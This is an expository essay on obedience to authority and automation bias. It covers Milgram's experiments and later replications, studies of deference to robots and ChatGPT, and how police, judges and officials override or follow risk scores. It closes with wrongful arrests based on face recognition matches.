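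Reicher and Haslam asked people to rate how far the teacher in each version would identify with the experimenter and with the learner, and the ratings correlated with obedience across 15 versions. Grzyb and Doliński also object that in one famous version experts thought the teacher would identify more with the learner, yet obedience was among the highest. This objection is weaker, because a correlation across 15 versions can hold despite one exception.

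The prods are also evidence in this dispute. The first three were requests or appeals to the needs of the experiment, and they usually worked. Critics of the agentic state say that the fourth, the only direct order, always failed, which is odd if the teachers were in a state of obedience. Grzyb and Doliński reply that a polite request from an authority can sound like a command, and that the fourth prod contradicted a promise that participants could withdraw at any time. In Milgram's description of the procedure, however, participants were promised only that they could keep the money whatever happened. Transcripts further complicate the dispute because they show that the experimenter often improvised arguments that were not on the list.

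Some direct evidence on responsibility comes from how participants, after the sessions, divided it for the learner's suffering among the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Those who had continued to the end gave the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than themselves, whereas the theory of the agentic state predicts a big difference. They might have answered differently during the sessions, since by the time they were asked, they believed they had hurt a man and had begun to reproach themselves.

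Some researchers think the teachers were mainly afraid of an awkward scene. Milgram noticed that they dreaded seeming arrogant or rude. Künstler (2024), whom Grzyb and Doliński cite, sorted the versions by whether a teacher had to confront the experimenter in order to stop. On average, about 55% of teachers went to the end in the versions that required a confrontation, compared with about 11% in the others. Künstler was sorting experiments whose results were already known, which makes it easier to find a pattern, but fear of confrontation explains the telephone version better than either of the other theories. It also makes it harder to distinguish the obedient constable from the fearful one. A teacher who would have stopped if he could have avoided a scene is responding to the consequences of refusing, even if they were only a few unpleasant minutes with the experimenter.

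### Whether the teachers believed in the shocks

All of these explanations assume that the teachers thought they were hurting someone. Milgram wrote in 1963 that with few exceptions they did, and that on average they rated the pain of the last shocks at 13.42 on a 14-point scale. But in the follow-up questionnaire in his 1974 book, only 56% said they had fully believed the shocks were real, and another 24% had doubts but thought they probably were.

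Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, published an analysis that one of Milgram's assistants had left in the archive. In 18 of the 23 versions, participants who fully believed in the shocks gave lower ones on average than those who did not. So the headline rate probably overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger, although some of those who fully believed still went to the end. (People may also adjust their memories. A teacher who went to 450 volts has a good reason to recall that he never quite believed it.)

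The doubters may have been more like the constable who trusted the flag than the one who obeyed his sergeant. A water inspector who took part in the telephone version said afterwards that Yale knew more than he did, and that if they thought it was all right, so did he. He believed that an expert institution had checked what he was doing, so he was relying on its competence. Milgram's experiments therefore don't isolate obedience as cleanly as their reputation suggests.

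### Replications

Ethics committees no longer allow Milgram's full procedure, so the American psychologist Jerry Burger (2009) stopped his version at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* explains that a high percentage of the people who passed that point in Milgram's laboratory continued to the end. Milgram's 1965 article reports that 33 of 40 teachers went past 150 volts and 26 of those 33 reached 450. In Burger's version, 70% were prepared to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

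Burger also had an actor refuse early on, and 63% of participants still continued. This may still be consistent with Milgram's finding that rebels reduce obedience. In Milgram's version, only 4 of the 40 participants had stopped by 150 volts, when the first rebel left, and the largest group stopped only after the second left at 210. One colleague's refusal may not be enough, or it may take time to have an effect.

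Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb have run the largest recent series of obedience experiments, in Poland. Holistic News' *The Power of Situation, or Why We Yield to Authority* puts it at about 700 participants over nearly a decade. In their 2025 experiment, 36 of 40 people in the standard role (90%) pressed all ten switches in the shortened procedure. The tenth switch is 150 volts, and 39 of the 40 teachers in Milgram's 1965 baseline pressed it too, so the 90% is not a rise from Milgram's 65%, which counts those who completed his full procedure. The Polish team had also removed the learner's final demand to be let out.

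Grzyb and Doliński wanted to know whether people would obey less if they had spent eight minutes teaching the learner before punishing him. Of those who had, 31 of 40 pressed all ten switches, and the difference from 36 was not statistically significant. Their Bayesian analysis favoured no difference in full obedience by about seven to one. Still, the teachers needed more prodding than the others, and this difference was significant. The authors write that a few minutes of teaching "tremendously influenced" what people did, which is too strong for a result like that. (Researchers have since put language models through Milgram's procedure as well.)

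### Feeling less responsible under orders

People's own reports of responsibility are hard to trust, so *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016) used an indirect measure. When someone acts voluntarily, the action and its result seem closer together in time than they are. Psychologists treat this compression as a sign of the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. In the experiment, one volunteer pressed keys that could take money from another or give them a painful shock, sometimes choosing freely and sometimes under the experimenter's orders. A tone followed each key press after a fraction of a second, and the volunteer pressing the keys estimated the delay.

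The delays seemed longer to the volunteers under orders than after free choices, and their brains also responded less to the results of their actions. The harm was real and the volunteers knew it, so the finding can't be dismissed on the grounds that they suspected the shocks were fake. It gives some support to Milgram's idea that people under orders feel less like the authors of their actions. It does not establish that this feeling makes them obey, because the feeling could equally result from having obeyed. A person told which key to press also has less choice, regardless of who gives the instruction.

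In 2025 Caspar and others took the same measure inside a brain scanner, with 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians. The sense of agency was again lower under orders, including for people who passed an order on to someone else. The researchers found no reliable difference between cadets and civilians in the brain regions involved, but the samples are too small to show that military training makes no difference. Even a simple comparison of groups this size will reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which most psychologists would call large. Officer cadets are also training to give orders, so they may not represent privates or constables well.

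### Machines as authorities

Milgram came closest to putting a machine in charge in a version of his experiment where the experimenter left the building and the teacher followed recorded instructions. Fifteen of 40 teachers continued to the highest shock, fewer than when the experimenter was in the room. But the recorded voice was still a scientist's. Software would have authority of its own only if people followed its directions even when they thought it was wrong.

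*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports a well-known experiment in which a robot led people to a meeting room. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back, although participants knew the way they had come in. All 26 followed it, including the half who had seen it guide them badly a few minutes earlier. They may have felt they should obey the robot, or they may have assumed that an emergency robot knew the building better than they did. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but the second seems more likely, which would make this a case of automation bias.

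In a further test, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Science in Poland, the Polish Press Agency's science site, writes that most people decided to follow it. Robinette and colleagues claim only that most people did not leave safely the way they had come in. That would also include anyone who stayed where they were.

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) put a robot in the experimenter's place in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*. Twenty people took orders from the robot and 20 from a man presented as a professor. In each group, 18 pressed all ten switches. The design separates obedience from trust in the robot's accuracy fairly well, because the learner's mistakes were obvious and the robot wasn't offering an opinion about them. But it doesn't separate obedience to the robot from obedience to the people who put it there, because participants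 could assume that the university had approved whatever the robot told them to do, as the water inspector did with Yale.

The result also does not show that robots and professors have equal authority. With 20 people in each group, the true obedience rates could differ by almost 20 percentage points. The experiment ended at a voltage by which only one of the 40 teachers in Milgram's baseline had refused, which left little room for a difference to appear.

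In a 2013 experiment by Cormier and others, people were given the long, dull task of renaming thousands of computer files one at a time while an experimenter urged them on. Under a human experimenter, 86% kept going until the 80 minutes were up, compared with 46% under a small humanoid robot. People don't need to trust a robot's judgement to rename files, so this design is better at separating authority from trust, and the human had considerably more authority. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) replicated and extended this work, and participants again showed significant obedience to a humanoid robot.

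Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, came closest to removing competence as a factor. They showed 977 Americans a screen with 20 coins on it, each worth ten cents. One coin disappeared every second, and participants could press a button at any time to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a sign on the screen changed, which took 12 seconds and cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. Half the participants learned that ChatGPT had chosen it, and the other half that another participant in online studies had. In the first group, 64.3% followed the rule, compared with 63.9% in the second. Suri and colleagues had expected more people to follow the human's rule, but their statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 6.7 percentage points.

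The task had no right answer, so people were not deferring to ChatGPT's expertise. They may not have been deferring to ChatGPT at all, since people may simply follow rules, whoever writes them. The human in the comparison was a stranger with no authority over them, and earlier participants had complied at a similar rate, about 58%, when the experimenter set the rule. About a third said they would comply however few other people disapproved of breaking the rule. The rest were more sensitive to opinion, and in the ChatGPT group compliance rose from 44% when almost nobody would disapprove to 74% when almost everyone would. People who obey ChatGPT as readily as a stranger might not obey it as readily as a sergeant, and in this task only the person who obeyed lost anything by it.

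Police software seldom has to rely on its own authority, because officers use it under the authority of a police force. Two versions of Milgram's experiment suggest how much this might matter. In both, the experimenter was called away and an apparent fellow volunteer took over. When the experimenter had given this man authority to choose the voltage, 11 of 20 teachers continued to the highest level, compared with 4 of 20 when he only suggested voltages and the teacher chose. If a force tells its officers to act on every flag, an officer who follows one against her own judgement is obeying the force, whatever she thinks of the software. Telling her instead that a flag is never an instruction may not help much if her sergeant treats it as one, as some managers did in the Polish employment offices.

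## How often police, judges and officials follow the machine

Skitka could calculate how often her students followed a wrong directive because she planted the errors herself. A police force or court seldom knows which of its software's outputs are wrong, so it usually has only an override rate, the share of machine recommendations that overseers change or reject.

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. One overseer overrides exactly those 50, and another overrides 50 at random. Both follow the software 95% of the time, but the second would probably miss nearly all the errors.

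| Overseer | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs overturned | Errors in the final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Overrides the 50 wrong outputs | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides 50 at random (on average) | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |

The random overseer nearly doubles the number of errors, yet she overrides the machine as often as the perfect overseer does. A reviewer can tell them apart only by checking which cases they overrode, and a small sample is enough. If the reviewer re-examined 20 overrides from each, all 20 of the perfect overseer's would be justified, compared with about one of the random overseer's. The reviewer should also check some accepted cases, because an overseer who corrects only the three most obvious errors makes no unjustified overrides but still misses the other 47 errors.

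An override rate does at least give the maximum number of errors a person could have corrected. Someone who overrides 1% of these outputs can have corrected at most 10 of the 50 errors.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes such a check on real decisions. Staff at an American child-maltreatment hotline used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and for a time a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. The researchers worked out the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is some of the best evidence that overseers can spot a machine's errors in practice. But the hotline staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, while a police officer at someone's door may have only the machine's warning.

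### Civil servants, police officers and selective adherence

An override rate also conceals selective adherence, in which people accept the machine advice that fits what they already believe and discount the rest.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. In the first experiment, 605 participants gave the algorithm's prediction no more weight than the expert's, and the researchers concluded that there was no evidence of automation bias. However, this comparison would miss overreliance on the algorithm if people relied too much on the expert as well.

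The second experiment, with 904 people, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction that the teacher would perform poorly when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made little difference.

The third study tested 1,345 civil servants, and selective adherence did not appear. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. This explanation may be right, but the experiment had no comparison group of officials from before the scandal. The evidence for selective adherence in this work therefore comes from members of the public, not officials.

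*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), the Dutch experiment with 124 police officers in Romeo and Conti's review, tested a milder version in which the prior belief was professional knowledge instead of a stereotype. In each scenario, officers helped fence off the area around a crime by choosing between two locations, one of which a mock AI system recommended. Interviews with police had established which location most officers would favour. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, they expected the robbers to flee by the highway. The officers completed 294 scenarios in all and rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7.

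Officers gave recommendations that matched professional judgement an average score of about 5.25, and those that contradicted it about 4.9, which is still above the midpoint of the scale. The difference is statistically significant but small. Explaining the AI's reasoning had no significant effect.

According to the abstract, officers "trust and follow" advice they agree with, but the evidence that they follow it is weaker than the evidence that they trust it. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to take it, though the result was barely statistically significant. Combined with the estimated effect of agreement on trust, this result implies that agreeing with a recommendation would, by raising trust, increase an officer's chance of following it from 50% to about 52%. Agreement could also affect the choice in ways that the trust ratings don't capture. The researchers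 left out of their analysis a group that had received no recommendation, so the results don't show how often officers would have picked the same location unaided.

The study also did not treat either location as the correct one. An officer who rejects the back road because robbers usually take the highway may be right, and his scepticism would then be good policing, not bias. Selten and colleagues add that automation bias mainly occurs in fields where people have long experience of very reliable systems, and these officers were using theirs for the first time.

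### An experiment on oversight and discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment with people who make hiring and lending decisions for a living (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The professionals earned more if they picked people who had done well.

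Of the professionals, 460 decided without AI advice. Another 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 used a "generic" AI that took both into account, strongly favouring men and somewhat favouring Germans. The researchers told them that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but they did not follow either very readily. Even when an AI rated one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice, and Gaudeul and colleagues call the result algorithm aversion. That label seems a little harsh, because the professionals got no feedback on how good the advice was. The researchers had also trained the AI on the same 528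 applicants and had not tested it on anyone else, so its advice was probably better in the experiment than it would have been for other applicants.

The AI's advice still changed who was chosen, even though professionals were reluctant to follow it. Professionals deciding alone had favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and against Italians. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from this that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, and the experiment supports that. But professionals would presumably have discriminated more if they had followed the generic AI in every case, since their reluctance reduced the effect of bad advice as well as good.

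The experiment is weaker evidence of selective adherence than its conclusion implies. Gaudeul and colleagues write that professionals followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. But a manager who prefers men will choose more men with or without a machine's advice, so he will seem to follow a machine that favours men. Selective adherence also requires the advice to have a bigger effect on people who already agree with it. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI.

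In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees said they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective, and none expressed willingness to challenge the organisation's guidelines. That resembles obedience more than automation bias. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the machine.

### When deferring to everything would be better

Selective adherence can be worse than unquestioning obedience, because an officer who never questions the machine at least treats everyone it flags alike. Suppose software flags 500 people in each of two neighbourhoods and is wrong about 25 in each. An officer who accepts every flag makes 50 wrongful arrests, split evenly. A second officer thinks that people from the north side are mostly criminals, so he checks only the southern flags and corrects all 25 errors there. His override rate of 2.5% suggests that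 he uses his own judgment, and he makes half as many wrongful arrests, but all of them are of people from the north side.

He can be defended for making 25 wrongful arrests rather than 50 only if he doesn't also ignore the software when it clears someone. If he arrests 30 innocent northerners whom it had rated as no concern, because he thinks it lacks local knowledge, his total rises to 55, and he has done more harm than the officer who never looked.

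The machine also makes it easier for him to act on his prejudice. Without it, he would need more than a hunch about the neighbourhood to justify each northern arrest. Now he can write down a risk score or a face match and leave the neighbourhood out, and he may honestly believe that this evidence convinced him. If the software disagrees with him, he can still make the arrest.

Errors that arise when officers use the software selectively are also harder to repair, because testing the software will not expose selective use and making it fairer may do little to change how those officers behave. If officers accept every output, someone can test the software, find that it does badly on one group and fix it, which will also improve the arrests.

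### Judges who overrule risk scores

American judges overrule the machine far more often than one might expect from the simulator experiments. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that in Kentucky, the default for defendants at low or moderate risk was release without monetary bail, but the median judge granted it to only 37% of them. It also reports that in Virginia, where a risk score is used to recommend some nonviolent offenders for alternatives to jail or prison, the median judge diverted about 40% of those recommended.

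The recommendation changed even fewer decisions than the 40% suggests. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared Virginia offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff. These offenders were nearly alike, except that only those below the cutoff received the recommendation. It made them 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison and shortened their sentences by about 23%. Most of the other offenders whom judges diverted would probably have avoided jail or prison anyway. An override rate counts a judge as complying whether the recommendation changed the decision or only matched it.

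The scores seem to have moved punishment from low-risk to high-risk offenders without reducing the total. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

Judges had a respectable reason for some of the overrides. Young people reoffend more, so the algorithm gave them higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as grounds for leniency. If judges had complied fully, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by only 4. These judges disagreed with the software's designers about how to act on the prediction, but they need not have doubted the prediction itself. An auditor who counted each of these overrides as a mistake would be taking a side in that disagreement. The published version of the study (2024) also describes the judges'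 departures from the recommendations as systematic and suggestive of alternative objectives.

Other overrides are harder to defend. Racial disparities did not detectably change across Virginia as a whole, but they grew in the courts where the score had most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with black defendants who had the same scores. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, similarly found that recommendations of leniency widened the gap in lenient bail between black and white defendants with identical risk scores. Both results look like selective adherence in court. Defendants with the same score can differ in ways that a judge may properly consider, so neither result proves prejudice, but it is worrying that both show the same pattern.

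Albright also suggests why judges follow a recommendation when they do. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40%, and she thinks this may be because it reduced the blame judges would face for a mistake. If a person they release commits another crime, judges who followed the recommendation can point to it instead of taking the blame alone. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac much the same about the consequences they face when a release goes wrong. The fearful constable made an arrest because refusing was risky for her. For these judges, release was the risky decision, and the machine's recommendation made it safer for them. Fear of blame can therefore push an overseer towards a machine's advice regardless of its accuracy.

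Judging whether an override was right is especially difficult in bail cases, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if free. A randomised trial gets around part of this problem. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge received a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, in randomly chosen cases. In preliminary data on about 1,900 cases, providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. A further analysis by Eli Ben-Michael and others, published in 2025, found that the recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge.

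### VioGén and partner violence in Spain

Spanish police override their software much less often than these judges do. Since 2007 they have used a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who reports a violent partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire of about 35 items on topics such as threats, weapons and earlier violence. A formula converts the answers into one of five risk levels (negligible, low, medium, high or extreme), and the level determines what protection the police provide. Officers may raise the level but not lower it.

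Officers keep the automatic level in about 95% of cases, according to a 2022 audit by Eticas, an organisation that examines the social effects of algorithms. This figure doesn't measure how often they agree with the formula, because officers who think a score is too high have no way to record that. Officers also supply the answers used to calculate the score, so those who want a higher level can sometimes get it by answering a doubtful item in the way that raises the woman's score. The system then records that the officer accepted its score.

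Eticas used public data and interviews and had no access to the system's internal records, so it could not check which scores officers had changed or whether those changes were right. Most of the women it interviewed reported problems with the questionnaire. This matters because an officer who accepts the score also relies on whatever answers a frightened person could give at a police station, perhaps an hour after an assault.

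The *New York Times* reported in 2024 on a judicial review of 98 women killed by partners or former partners. VioGén had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. Most women in the system are at those two levels, so many of the deaths would occur there even if the formula worked fairly well, and the 55 cases are weaker evidence of omission errors than they look. If 85% of women were at the two lowest levels, a figure chosen for illustration, the other 15% would account for 43 of the 98 deaths, and a woman at one of the upper levels would be more than four times as likely to be killed as a woman at one of the lower two. Even a score that is informative about the group can be disastrous for a woman whose officer sees "low" and looks no further.

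Anyone who knows how a case ended will find warning signs in it. To find out whether the officers should have overridden those 55 scores, a reviewer would therefore have to read the files as they stood at the time, mixed in with files on women who came to no harm.

Spain introduced a revised system, VioGén 2, in January 2025. It abolished the negligible level, so every woman with an active case is now rated at low risk or above. This guards against one of the formula's worst errors, rating a woman in danger as negligible risk, without relying on an officer to notice it. But a woman rated low who should be rated high still needs an officer who is willing to raise the score.

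## Arrests made on a face recognition match

A detective who gets a name from face recognition software may know only that the person resembles somebody in a photograph, whereas Spanish officers who use VioGén have usually met the woman whose risk they are rating. Several people usually handle the case between the search and the arrest, and any of them could stop the arrest. But they mostly work from what the previous person passed on, so an early mistake can go unnoticed through every later check.

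### From a photograph to an arrest

A search starts with a probe image, a picture of the person the police want to identify, such as a still from a shop's camera. The software converts the face into numbers, compares them with the numbers for each face in a database, and returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, use a database with about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driver's licence photos, according to The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. An analyst or detective compares the candidates with the probe and may pick one as a lead. The police may then show that person's photo to a witness in a line-up, ask a judge for a warrant, and send officers to make the arrest.

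Candidates often come with a score, which is easy to misread. A "93% match" means that two images are similar on a scale the software's maker chose. It doesn't mean a 93% chance that they show the same person, let alone a 93% chance that this person committed the crime. If one stranger in a million would score 93 or more against a particular probe, a search of 40 million photos would turn up about 40 such strangers. The culprit would be one face among 41, if he was in the database at all. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports that Jacksonville officers wrongly arrested Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man, over a stolen car after software identified him "at 85 percent accuracy". The 85 was presumably a similarity score, because a single identification is either right or wrong.

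Better software can only partly solve this problem. In an invented example, if the culprit is in the database in 60% of searches and ranks first in 95% of those, the top candidate is right in 57% of all searches (0.60 × 0.95). In the 40% where the culprit isn't in the database, any top candidate the software returns is an innocent person who looks like him. Software that always ranked the culprit first when he was in the database would raise the 57% only to 60%.

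The next check is the human reviewer. Suppose she accepts 90% of the correct top candidates and 30% of the wrong ones. The 30% is a guess, though Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, cite studies in which professional face examiners averaged error rates of around 30%. In 1,000 searches:

| | Top candidate is the culprit | Top candidate is someone else |
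|---|---|---|
| Software returns the candidate | 570 | 430 |
| Reviewer accepts the candidate | 513 | 129 |

Her review removes most of the errors, but one in five of the people she accepts (129 of 642) is still the wrong person.

A photo line-up would reduce that further if witnesses picked culprits much more often than lookalikes. But the software chose the lookalike from millions of people because he resembles the culprit, and a witness who saw the culprit for a few seconds may be just as likely to pick him. If witnesses pick both at the same rate, one suspect in five will still be the wrong person, and the file will now contain an eyewitness identification. Something like this happened to Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested in 2023 while she was pregnant. Software had listed her as a possible match to petrol station footage of a person wanted for carjacking, and the victim then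 picked her photo from a line-up.

A prosecutor or judge who reads such a file may count the software's match, the detective's comparison and the witness's choice as three separate pieces of evidence, even though all three could rest on the same resemblance.

### What a suggested match does to the reviewer

The table is based on the assumption that a reviewer's standards don't change when software has already suggested an answer. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this with 376 volunteers in Maryland. The volunteers looked at 12 pairs of similar faces and rated on a seven-point scale how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The other two groups also saw a label with each pair, either "same person" or "different people". One of these groups believed the labels were a computer's decisions,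 and the other believed they were a human's. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of the people in these two groups and "different people" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

The labels shifted volunteers' ratings by about one step, enough to turn "not sure" into "somewhat certain". Volunteers said they trusted computers more than humans, but labels from either source influenced them equally. The labels did not make them worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. Howard and colleagues conclude that the volunteers were still paying attention to the faces but had changed how much resemblance they required before calling a pair a match. This is therefore bias rather than complacency, and telling a detective to look more carefully may not correct it.

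Since a human's verdict had the same effect as a computer's, a second reviewer who knows the first one's decision is likely to repeat the first one's error. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) tested a more extreme version, in which people learned the verdict of a fictional "super-recogniser", someone with exceptional skill at recognising faces. Their own decisions moved towards that verdict, and being good at recognising faces did not prevent this.

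Police working conditions probably make the bias worse. Face masks, which make comparison harder, increased the algorithm's influence in a study by Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) reports a similar effect for time pressure, and describes an earlier experiment in which people followed on-screen labels even after being told to ignore them. In other experiments it describes, help from a real algorithm made people more accurate than they were alone. A police force that hid the software's answer from reviewers would lose some of that benefit.

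In the main experiment by Stewart and Kukucka, 149 members of the public compared a robber's face with three candidates, to whom the researchers had randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the robber, rating him 4.21 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.20 for the one with the lowest. Yet the scores had no effect on whom they identified as the robber, and each candidate got about a third of the choices. Most participants failed a memory check about the candidates afterwards, so some may have paid little attention to the scores. In a second task, participants most often picked whichever man they believed had committed similar crimes before, and a mugshot database will often supply a criminal record along with the face.

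More worryingly, 110 of the 149 people identified someone in the first task, even though "none of them" was an option and all three candidates were lookalikes whom the researchers had found online and presumed innocent. Compared with them, a reviewer who accepts only 30% of wrong candidates is doing well, although these people were untrained and had no reason to fear jailing anyone.

### The arrest of Angela Lipps

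In April and May 2025, a woman used fake identity cards to defraud several banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake ID through Clearview AI, a commercial system with billions of photos scraped from the internet. Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes* that the search produced a potential suspect who resembled Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, and that West Fargo police shared the result with Fargo police.

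Fargo's detectives then "assumed, wrongly", that West Fargo had also submitted surveillance photos of the woman in the banks, said David Zibolski, the police chief at the time. They also assumed that the ID was the one used in a Fargo incident on 9 May, according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*. Both assumptions matter because a thief can put someone else's picture on a fake ID. The software could have been right about whose face was on the card even if Lipps had nothing to do with the thefts.

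A Fargo detective compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and driver's licence photo, according to court documents described in Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026). This was the human review, but the detective already had a name, the situation Howard and colleagues studied. Prosecutors charged Lipps on 1 July, a judge issued a warrant that allowed her extradition, and officers arrested her in Tennessee on 14 July.

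She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, possibly in part for an unrelated probation violation, before arriving at the county jail in Fargo on 30 October. A Fargo detective first interviewed her on 19 December. Zibolski said that nobody had told his department she was in custody until 5 December. Her lawyer had bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, and she was released on 24 December, 163 days after her arrest. Prosecutors dropped the charges but can refile them.

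Zibolski at first said in an interview that his department had made no mistakes (WDAY Radio, *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*). About a week later he acknowledged errors. *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) quotes him defending the process on the grounds that the prosecutor and then the judge had reviewed the investigation and found probable cause. The case did pass every check, but a prosecutor and a judge who read a detective's file can usually catch only the mistakes visible in it, and nothing suggests that this file disclosed that the search had used only the fake ID.

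Lipps sued the city and the detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million in September 2026. She alleges that he treated the match as a positive identification and sought a warrant without corroborating it, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. She also alleges that he ignored visible differences, including a tattoo on her neck that the woman in the footage didn't have. If that is true, Heck was in much the same position as the invented constable who explained away a missing tattoo. Heck and the city deny that he misrepresented the match or relied on it alone. They admit that the Fargo police had no written policy on face recognition and gave no in-house training in it, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. By early December they had asked a federal judge to dismiss the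 case, as Electric 94.9 reported in *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

### The department that did not act

This case allows a rare comparison between two sets of overseers who had the same machine output. West Fargo had the match first, and told CNN that it forwarded no charges because it lacked the evidence to charge anyone. Lipps alleges that an investigator there considered her as a suspect but declined to seek a warrant, according to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*. She also alleges that a West Fargo captain called face recognition "close to a last-ditch effort", according to the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy, which cites Fox News.

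Several things may explain why the two departments acted differently. West Fargo's officers knew they had searched for a picture on a fake ID, while Fargo's believed the search had also covered the surveillance photos. According to Lipps, West Fargo also had a policy against relying on face recognition alone. Fargo's detectives got the name from fellow officers, so they may have thought the police had already checked it. Fargo also had its own footage and its own thefts to solve, so the two departments were weighing different evidence. Comparing two departments can't show which of these differences mattered, but it does make it hard to argue that the match left the police no choice.

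West Fargo deserves only partial credit, because it passed the name along. Its restraint may also be unusual. The Washington Post looked at 23 police departments with detailed records of their face recognition searches, and reported in January 2025 that 15 had arrested people on a match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. This is a count of departments, so it doesn't measure how often such arrests happened.

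### Jacksonville and Southampton

In May 2025 a man on a dating app sent sexual messages to an undercover officer in Jacksonville who was posing as a 13-year-old girl. He included two photos of a dark-haired man. Investigators searched the state's database for the face and found a supermarket assistant manager, whom The Florida Trib calls Nick. They arrested him at work six days after the conversation ended.

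The photos really were of Nick, so neither more accurate software nor a more careful reviewer would have made a difference. The sender, Richard Cook, a red-haired man with a previous conviction for the same offence, had taken them from the internet. The Florida Trib found no evidence that investigators had asked for the account's details or any phone data before the arrest. In 2018 police had identified Cook partly by tracing his phone number.

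Nick spent a night in jail, and a court ordered him to live apart from his children, one of them seven months old. A judge had approved the warrant, and prosecutors pursued the case before dropping it. Under the database's terms of use, results are only leads and are not probable cause on their own. The sheriff, T.K. Waters, evidently knew this. After an earlier wrongful arrest, he said that if an officer offered him a face recognition match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office".

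That rule had not helped Robert Dillon either. Police in nearby Jacksonville Beach arrested him in August 2024 for allegedly trying to lure a child from a McDonald's. Dillon told them he had been more than 300 miles away. The police's main evidence against his alibi was the match, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. An alibi is independent evidence that ought to test a match, but the police seem to have dismissed Dillon's because of the match.

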